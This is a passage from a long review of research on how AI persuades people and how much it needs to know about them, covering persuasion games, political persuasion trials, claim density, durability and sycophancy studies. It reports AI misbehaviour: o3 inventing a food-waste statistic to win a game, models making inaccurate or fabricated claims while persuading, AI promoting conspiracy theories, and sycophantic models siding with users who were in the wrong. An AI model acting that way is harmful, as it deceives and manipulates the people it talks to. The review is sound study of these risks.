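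Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen if given the same facts. In Hidden, o3 and the human persuaders would each have persuaded the bot in 2% of games. The human persuaders, like o3, were winning by means that wouldn't have worked on the bot. People also don't seem to plan much about someone's mind when they have an easier way to persuade them.

One easier way to persuade people is to let them talk. Human targets asked questions, such as which option was best for the environment, that revealed their values without the persuader having to ask. Moore and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. They argue that if persuaders had used what they heard to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot too. The bot's rule about ties weakens this argument a bit. A persuader who made A look only as good as C could persuade an obliging person but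 not the bot. People and the bot chose differently in 39% of games, and in about half of these, the person's choice and the bot's looked equally good on the facts disclosed.

In the other half, people chose better for themselves than the bot would have, judged by all nine facts. They never chose worse than the bot. So o3's success didn't depend on people making mistakes that a rational listener would have avoided, and in that sense it was not exploitation.

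Persuading the bot is an easy test, though, because the bot accepts everything it is told and doesn't account for what the persuader has left out. In every game, a fully informed target would prefer some proposal other than the persuader's. The target therefore misses its best option whenever the persuader succeeds, even though the persuader's proposal is sometimes better for the target than the one it initially chose. In the AI-policy example, moving from C to A raises the target's true score from zero to one, but B would have given it two. Targets' bonuses for making the best choice averaged nine cents.

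The comparison with the bot also leaves out invented details. In a game about school lunches, one target pointed out that proposal A was just as good for animals and gave students more choice. o3 replied that, according to studies, too much choice leads children to throw away more food, up to a fifth of trays, and the target eventually gave in. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises or lowers things like student choice, so o3 had no basis for the figure. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, and this reply seems to qualify even if the target lost nothing by the game's scoring.

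### Does it help to know the target?

In the third experiment, people chose by their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. This is closer to real persuasion, because a persuader can also try to change what the target cares about. In Hidden, o3 won 43% of games and human persuaders won 37%, again not a significant difference. In Revealed, where persuaders saw some of the target's survey answers, o3 won 94% and human persuaders won 54%.

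o3 won 10 of 23 games (43%) in Hidden and 17 of 18 (94%) in Revealed, which suggests that knowing the target helps it a great deal when someone supplies the knowledge. But these samples are small because Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't match the one their survey answers predicted. This removed 72% of o3's completed games in Hidden and 78% in Revealed. When they put those games back, the difference between o3's two conditions was no longer significant. o3 was still significantly better than human persuaders in Revealed, and it became significantly better in Hidden too.

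The exclusions probably affect how much the survey answers seem to help, because the survey correctly predicted the remaining targets' choices and so gave o3 an accurate description of them. An assistant with a less accurate description might gain much less. In the role-play experiment, where the descriptions were accurate by design, o3 did 15 percentage points better in Revealed, but the difference was not significant. That experiment also had heavy exclusions and only 35 to 62 games in each cell. The firm evidence that supplied knowledge helps o3 comes from the experiment with the bot.

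Other work gives some support to the idea that modelling the target helps. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small persuader with a module that predicts how far its opponent agrees with possible objections. The persuader did 39.4% better, in relative terms, than the much larger GPT-4o. Example dialogues in *Ψ-Bench* (2026) suggest the same. In one, the persuader identified its client as a lab technician and won by helping the client separate metaphor from reality. General arguments often did worse, even when they scored well for quality.

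The opponents in *ToMAP* were language models, which may not change their minds the way people do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated targets with real people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. An AI judge gave ordinary language-model targets about 65 out of 100 for human-likeness and gave the real people 80.

In the same study, GPT-5 argued with people, who said how far they agreed with a claim after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their views. The others' views shifted a lot early on, then partly shifted back before the conversation ended. In a sample of 32 people, neither the logic nor the emotion in GPT-5's messages was clearly linked to how far people's views shifted overall. A persuader that could tell early on whose views were likely to shift might save effort, but the study didn't test whether it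 would persuade more people.

o3's habit of disclosing many facts is another possible reason for its success, and much larger trials have examined how claim density and personalisation affect persuasion. In MindGames, the number of different facts a persuader disclosed didn't predict success with human targets. In the role-play games, longer messages went with less success.

### Does failing to ask mean having no model?

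Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind. They suggest that it relies on associations, while people can also represent mental states as causes. The results against the bot fit this account, but they could also come from a model that understands minds fairly well but plans conversations badly. To win in Hidden, a persuader has to hold back its arguments, ask about both values and knowledge, and remember the answers before choosing what to disclose. Moore and colleagues accept that o3 could fail because it plans poorly over multiple steps or loses track of what it has learned.

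The best evidence on this comes from variants of the game in the 2025 study. When Moore and colleagues showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, its success rate in Hidden rose from about 20% to 60%. When they replaced free conversation with a fixed menu that made it either ask about the target's mental states or disclose something on every turn, it won 80% of games. Each result comes from only 20 games, and no humans played the variants. Even so, winning Hidden requires asking the right questions and then disclosing the right facts, and with the menu o1-preview did both in four games out of five. It seems to have lacked the habit of asking first, an option the menu made hard to overlook. In the ordinary game, it disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people.

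Hinting to o1-preview that it could ask about preferences did not make it win more often. Weaker models, such as GPT-4o, asked more questions in the variants but still didn't win more. So the models failed in at least two ways, since o1-preview could use the answers but rarely asked for them, while GPT-4o couldn't use them well even when it had them.

The bot may also have put o3 at a disadvantage. Language models learn from text in which people mostly cooperate, and this bot broke ordinary conversational rules by never volunteering anything. It also relied on GPT-4o to recognise what persuaders had disclosed. A person checked 74 messages from the three experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed the disclosures in 8 of the 34 messages that contained any. Such errors could make the bot ignore a winning message, though they would also hurt human persuaders.

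The asymmetry between manipulating and improving depends more on what o3 needed to do than on what it could do. It won about half its Hidden games with human targets after asking them almost nothing, so persuading someone in one conversation can take very little knowledge of that particular person. It may still take a lot of knowledge of people in general, since o3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including many arguments and people's replies to them. MindGames can't show whether o3 gained shallow knowledge from this or something deeper.

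Moore and colleagues also did not give any persuader the opposite goal, of helping people reach the choice that was best for them. That experiment would be informative with human targets, because people may tire of a full list of facts or misjudge what they want, so the helper might need to understand them after all.

### Newer models

The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and more recent models do better on several tests of reasoning about minds. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while the computer played an employer who chose whether to inspect and anticipated how the employee would react. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a version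 of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people by adjusting to how many steps ahead each opponent was reasoning.

That is evidence that language models can use a model of another mind to guide their actions. But players see the opponent's move after every round, so they can learn about the opponent by watching. Earning more also doesn't always mean understanding the opponent better. When Sohail and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its earnings rose by more than half, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

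Success on one such test is a poor guide to success on another. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave two classic psychological tasks to nine models that process both images and text. One task requires taking the visual perspective of someone who sees less than you do, and the other, reading intentions into the movements of animated triangles. No single model came closest to typical adults on both tasks.

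*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to MindGames, tests whether models can change beliefs through actions rather than arguments. Models had to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For example, a model might have to make a character believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people, though its results varied more from one setting to another.

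This task requires planning to change a mind, but it leaves out the step o3 failed at, which is asking questions to discover preferences. The characters have no preferences to discover and go wherever the model sends them. Slater and colleagues also caution that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts.

Both the people and the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. A player can give Olivia a true belief just by letting her see where the coffee machine is, but giving her a false one also requires working out what she would notice and keeping her from seeing it.

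## What drives AI persuasion, and how long does it last?

In MindGames, o3 persuaded people after asking them almost nothing, but the samples were small and nobody checked later whether the change had lasted. Much larger trials of AI persuasion help with both problems. They also give some idea of whether a persuader relied on knowledge of the topic, the person, or persuasion in general.

### Which changes made AI more persuasive

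Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with an opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. On average, a persuasive conversation raised final ratings by about 9 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes added.

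| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in openly available models | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in models already trained by their developers | 0.63 |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues | 0.26 (not significant) |
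| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect is a clear case of shallow psychological knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion most. This method, which is the search through a predictive model that Christiano described, increased the opinion shift produced by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

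Models built with more computing power were more persuasive overall, but this pattern was not reliable among the developers' own finished models. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size but with different later training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. That is more than the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Comparing different instructions gives a better idea of which knowledge mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight sets, and the one that emphasised facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction to "be as persuasive as you can". Two sets that relied heavily on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction. One had the model draw out the participant's views at length before arguing, and the other had it appeal to the participant's core moral values.

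### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against people with a record of persuading others. One group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies they would argue for, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. Participants chatted by text and didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

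The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a control group that had a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. None of the estimates for individual persuaders in the first two studies clearly matched the AI's.

A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length. They also brought back 43 of the debaters for about eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters and the limited AI were equally persuasive, with a difference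 of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7). At full speed, the AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

Slowing a model down leaves its knowledge intact, but once these models could write only as much as the debaters did, whatever knowledge of minds they had gave them no detectable advantage. Speed had let them use more of their knowledge about the policy.

### Counting claims

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell too, but only about half as much.

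Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the persuasive effect of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders against the logarithm of their average number of claims. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between groups, or 75% when they counted only accurate claims. On such a line, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion. For example, the full-speed AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

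The fit of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds because it comes from 13 averages, and the groups differed in much besides the number of claims they made. The coached debaters don't fit the pattern well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies they made about five after coaching. The slowed AI made about twelve and did no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully, or done something else that the count leaves out.

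The earlier *Levers* trials found a similar pattern. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density explained 44% of the variation between conditions.

One experiment suggests that more claims don't always make AI more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, so most of the effect depended on facts and arguments. In a version where the model kept its replies as short as possible, it made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, yet belief fell by 13.8 points.

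Costello and colleagues note that their comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points. Even so, the result for short replies doesn't fit a simple theory in which persuasion depends on the number of claims. At 0.3 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes a loss that large. The 0.3 figure comes from British politics and may not apply to American conspiracy theories, or the model may have dropped its weakest claims first.

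Where more claims do help, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument a particular person will accept, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The second would explain how a persuader can do without knowing its listener. If it can't tell whether she cares about cost or fairness, it can cover both in one message. The third would make the method closer to manipulation, because the method would exploit a mental shortcut. Their data can't separate these explanations.

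### How much does it help to know the person?

In the *Levers* trials, giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. The simplest method gave the model the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The most elaborate also used nine personal details, including age, education and party, to train the model that predicted which replies would be persuasive and to choose among those replies.

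The human persuaders in the expert trials had a similar experience, so the problem may not be that the models don't know how to use such details. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that tailoring could even make an assistant less persuasive. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers, along with expert advice to set aside a budget for the plan's risks. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for some participants it explained them in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added warmth through praise and emojis.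 The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

The tailoring in this experiment was superficial. Explaining flood risk to a nurse with comparisons from nursing doesn't require knowing what would change her mind, and it makes the explanation longer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding may have diluted the arguments. Participants' decisions also didn't follow their confidence closely. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

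Other results are more favourable to personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a persuader that is unsure about its listener may do better with a generic appeal than with a guess. In *Ψ-Bench*, models with access to a client's full profile were significantly more persuasive, although the clients were simulated and another model scored the results.

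A persuader can also learn useful things about a person during a conversation. In the *Levers* trials, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, perhaps partly because the model could answer the participant's objections. The AI in the conspiracy dialogues had more of this knowledge, because it started with the person's belief and their reasons for it. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect.

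Knowing someone's reasons means knowing something about them as an individual, but this knowledge is easy to get. The participants typed in their reasons before the conversation began. The AI didn't need to know why secret plots appeal to one person and not to her sister. In the Hidden condition of MindGames, o3 wasn't given this kind of information at the start.

### Getting people to act

Persuaders often want people to act as well as agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

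The second study compared eight strategies, including arousing empathy or outrage, leading people through a series of small commitments, and helping them plan exactly when and how they would sign. The effects ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The best strategy let the model combine all the others, and the worst was to supply facts about the issue, even though supplying facts was among the best ways to change attitudes.

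Across conditions, the effect on support for a petition had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing it (0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second). With only 15 and 8 conditions, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.5 in the first study, or 0.7 in the second, to be significant. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which left little variation to explain. These results don't establish that attitudes and actions are unrelated, but a persuader couldn't have found the best way to get signatures by measuring agreement.

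The problem with surrogates also arises within persuasion. An AI that learned from people's stated opinions would favour the facts strategy and so get the fewest signatures. It would still do well, because all eight strategies worked. Each added at least 16 points, and the best added 7.5 points more than the worst.

One reason may be that, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the effects on signing were concentrated among prior supporters, while attitudes shifted mainly among everyone else. Getting a supporter to sign may need little more than asking at a convenient moment. The requests in both studies were also small. Persuading someone to vaccinate her child or change her diet might depend much more on the strategy and on who she is.

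In the expert trials, AI also beat professionals at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased giving by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so it again used facts about the topic, but these facts were about the act of giving as well as the cause.

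### Supplying facts can be fair persuasion

These results partly support the conjecture that persuasion takes little knowledge. The models needed only shallow knowledge of psychology and hardly any of the individual, but they had extensive knowledge of politics, conspiracy theories and charities. Without such knowledge, an AI would have trouble making 37 claims about tax policy, for example.

So whether persuasion takes less knowledge than improvement depends on whether we count knowledge of the topic. In practice, a model can learn the facts about tax policy once, from text, before it talks to anyone, because they are the same for every listener. But many of the facts it needs to help the user with the year-long low mood are about her alone.

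Supplying facts may also be a legitimate way to change someone's mind. When done honestly, it is what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points when the model had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them, about the same as in the standard version. It fell by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which was not detectably different from the standard version either. We would not expect either result if the method relied on deceiving people about the AI's purpose. Someone may even be better off after giving up a false belief that frightened her or drove her friends away.

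In the *Levers* trials, however, only about 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

A model was no more persuasive when instructed to use fabricated information than when instructed to use real information. False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones, and listeners were bad at telling them apart. In the expert trials, the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

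If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a persuader needs less knowledge, because it doesn't have to know which claims are true. An assistant advising someone about her medicines does have to know, because a false claim about a dose can harm her however convincing it sounds.

The saving in knowledge is larger when the conclusion is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less successful. Later corrections also reversed the effect, so to make the false belief last, an AI would have to deal with whatever people heard afterwards.

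### What remains after months

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions within minutes of the conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found few later follow-ups. An early exception was OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reported that the model's spoken conversations had an effect of 0.8% on political opinions after a week.

In the *Levers* trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the expert trials in September 2026. They asked the same policy questions and offered participants in the donation study a new £1 bonus, any part of which they could give to Save the Children.

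| Persuader and outcome | Effect right after | Time to follow-up | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, political attitudes | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points |
| People, political attitudes | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points (not detectable) |
| AI, donation from £1 | 21.3 pence | about 4.5 months | Not detectable |
| Canvassers, donation from £1 | 6.6 pence | about 4.5 months | Not detectable |

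At the follow-up, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk by about 85%. The 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so it was probably real but could be tiny. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered their plan for this follow-up in advance, and about two-thirds of the participants in the attitude studies responded. When the researchers adjusted for those who didn't return, they still found that AI remained more persuasive than people.

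The two follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. In the expert trials, about 14% remained, mostly measured at ten months. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it fits a pattern in which most people return to their old view and a few arguments have a lasting effect.

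Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the human persuaders did. One might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, quick messages gave participants little time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions people haven't thought through are less likely to last.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced these dialogues in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They followed people for two months and found a durable reduction. The immediate effects were also unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* replicated the immediate effect with a proper control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something else. If these effects outlast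 political ones, it may be because someone who has learned that her main piece of evidence was false has less reason to return to the belief, while a voter keeps hearing both sides. This explanation is a guess, and a two-month follow-up is much shorter than a ten-month one.

### Does listening make persuasion last?

Deep canvassing is the best-known human method for changing attitudes over the long term. The canvasser asks people about their views, listens at length without judging, and only then makes a case. The standard example is *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's field experiment with door-to-door canvassers. Some researchers credit the lasting effect to the sustained and respectful conversation.

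If they are right, knowing the person might matter more for lasting persuasion than for immediate persuasion. This would fit the theorems discussed earlier and would weaken the asymmetry for lasting persuasion.

The AI trials don't settle this. Models instructed to use deep canvassing were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction, but the comparison used opinions measured right after the conversation, and a method with a smaller initial effect could still have a longer-lasting one. The professional canvassers in the expert trials were mostly experienced in fundraising, and they were texting strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a recent study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Perhaps deep canvassing works for some other reason, such as the effect of someone coming to the door.

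A persuader doesn't have to understand why listening helps, either. A company could learn from A/B tests that asking three questions first makes changes of opinion last longer, though each test would take months.

### Could repetition replace understanding?

If persuasion fades, the obvious remedy is to do it again. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation raises someone's agreement by a points and that a fraction r of any change survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total change would settle at

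a / (1 − r) just after each conversation, and a × r / (1 − r) just before the next.

If she had one conversation a month, each raised her agreement by 10 points, and 40% of the gain remained a month later, her agreement would eventually move between 6.7 and 16.7 points above where it started. To keep it there, the persuader would only need to continue talking to her, without learning anything more about her.

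The calculation assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. It might work less well, because the AI may run out of new facts, she may get bored, or a friend may give her the other side. It might also work better, because she may come to trust the AI more. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effects they measured.

Data from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) could help here. In the study, 770 Italian adults each discussed climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported each week how far they thought their opinions had changed. But the models had instructions to point out fallacies in what people wrote, not to move everyone towards one position. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations,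 and they may have been unusually willing to talk to an AI.

Keeping people's attention is likely to be even harder outside research. The British trials recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the expert trials, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes arguing about policy. In the *Levers* trials, they could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee but stayed for an average of seven, so the conversations seem to have held their interest. People who aren't being paid might never start a conversation, though. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

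So a persuader that relies on repetition needs access to people more than insight into them. An assistant that people already open every day has that access, and mainly has to keep them coming back. A helper can use repetition too. A weekly reminder to call a friend may do more good than one excellent conversation about loneliness, but the helper first has to know that calling a friend would help.

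## How little knowledge does it take to move moods and ratings?

The AI persuaders in these trials had a lot of information about tax policy or conspiracy theories and very little about their listeners. Putting someone in a good mood, or getting them to press a thumbs-up button, may not even require knowledge of a topic.

### Films, music and sad memories

Psychologists who study how mood affects memory or judgement need a reliable way to produce a mood. As *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* describes, they show people film clips, play them music, ask them to recall events from their own lives, or have them read emotional texts. An experimenter can show everyone a clip that worked in earlier studies. This takes shallow psychological knowledge and no knowledge of the individual.

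*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found that these methods had an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need only about ten people per arm to detect an effect that large. People also reacted more strongly to negative material than to positive material. So even over a few minutes, it seems easier to make someone feel worse than better with the same tools and knowledge.

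Some of the effect may come from participants guessing the study's purpose. Someone who watches a sad film and then gets a questionnaire about her mood can easily work out which answer the experimenter expects. In a 1996 meta-analysis of these methods, Rainer Westermann and colleagues found that effects tended to be smaller when researchers hid the purpose or took other precautions against such guesses.

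The task can also change people's answers. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* looked at ten procedures in which people recalled neutral events, and their negative feelings shifted by 0.43 standard deviations. The estimate for positive feelings was 0.10, but its interval was far too wide to be informative. Some of the effect of recalling a sad event may therefore come from the task rather than from the event's sadness.

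The average of 1.32 is also a poor guide to how people feel later. Researchers use these methods to change moods temporarily, and they usually measure the mood soon after the film or music ends. A change that lasts twenty minutes is enough for most experiments, so they have little reason to look for methods whose effects last for days.

### The Facebook experiment

Outside the laboratory, a much weaker intervention had a much smaller effect. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. Facebook left out some of the positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words, so the method needed no knowledge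 of the users or of what the posts meant.

Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need around 40,000 people in each group to detect an effect of that size. As Pew Research Center (2014) pointed out, even tiny differences are statistically significant in a sample as large as Facebook's.

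Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread between people without their awareness. But the experiment measured words, and people may choose their words to fit in. Someone with a gloomy feed might not share her holiday photos, even if she feels as cheerful as before. The public objected less to the size of the effect than to the researchers' methods. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes an outcry over the fact that users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's ordinary terms of service.

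The experiment supports a modest version of the asymmetry. Facebook needed only a list of words and no theory to shift what people expressed, but the shift was minute. The laboratory effects are many times larger, perhaps because participants give the film their full attention and report their mood straight away. A feed is only one of many things that affect a person during the week.

### How a question about politics lowers life satisfaction

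Reports of wellbeing can change even when the person's life doesn't. The American polling company Gallup asks people to rate their lives on a ladder, where the top rung is the best possible life for them and the bottom rung is the worst. For a time, it asked questions about politics first. To test whether this affected the answers, it randomly chose half of its respondents to get the political questions. Those questions lowered the average rating by 0.67 of a rung.

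The economist Angus Deaton, who analysed these data to see how the financial crisis had affected Americans' wellbeing, compared this effect with that of making everyone unemployed. The political questions also affected later answers, including how people rated their emotions and standard of living. Gallup hadn't meant to lower anyone's score and didn't notice at first that it had. So it takes no knowledge to move this proxy, at least by accident and in the wrong direction.

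Most of the effect was easy to remove. In April 2009 Gallup began asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives, between the political questions and the ladder. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), this eliminated more than 80% of the effect. The political questions had probably made people think about the state of the country, and the new question brought their own lives back to mind.

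An assistant could use the same knowledge to get a high life-satisfaction score. It could avoid the news, ask the user about her favourite niece, and then ask the user to rate her own life. But this would only affect the answer she gave the assistant, and would probably make little difference if her doctor asked her the same question the next day.

Other context effects have turned out to be weaker than psychologists once believed. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people who answered a telephone survey on a sunny day were more satisfied with their lives than people who answered on a rainy one. Many textbooks cited this finding as an example of how unreliable such answers are. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), by Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless, found no reliable sign of the effect in data from over a million Americans.

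Weather does seem to affect what people express at the time. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and those of their friends in other cities, where it wasn't raining. So a passing influence can affect someone's posts without affecting how she judges her life. For a manipulator whose proxy is life satisfaction, people's answers are harder to change than the sunshine study suggested.

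### Telling people they are in the right

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

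Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

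| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the reply's quality | Willingness to use the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

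Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% of these messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Telling people the reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but had no detectable effect on how far the reply changed their judgement. A warmer tone had no detectable effect on their judgement either.

The experiments compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. They also don't show that the sycophantic replies made anyone's life worse. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, and some participants in the live chats may have been in the right.

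The two kinds of reply still differ in how much the adviser has to know. To judge fairly whether a user should apologise to her sister, an adviser would want to hear the sister's account, or at least imagine it. An adviser who tells every user she did the right thing doesn't need to do either. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, though participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

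### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral group and followed people for longer. It used GPT-4o for every group. A single set of instructions made the model sycophantic, but making it neutral took a second step that removed validating language from its replies. That difference reflects how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and may not hold for other models.

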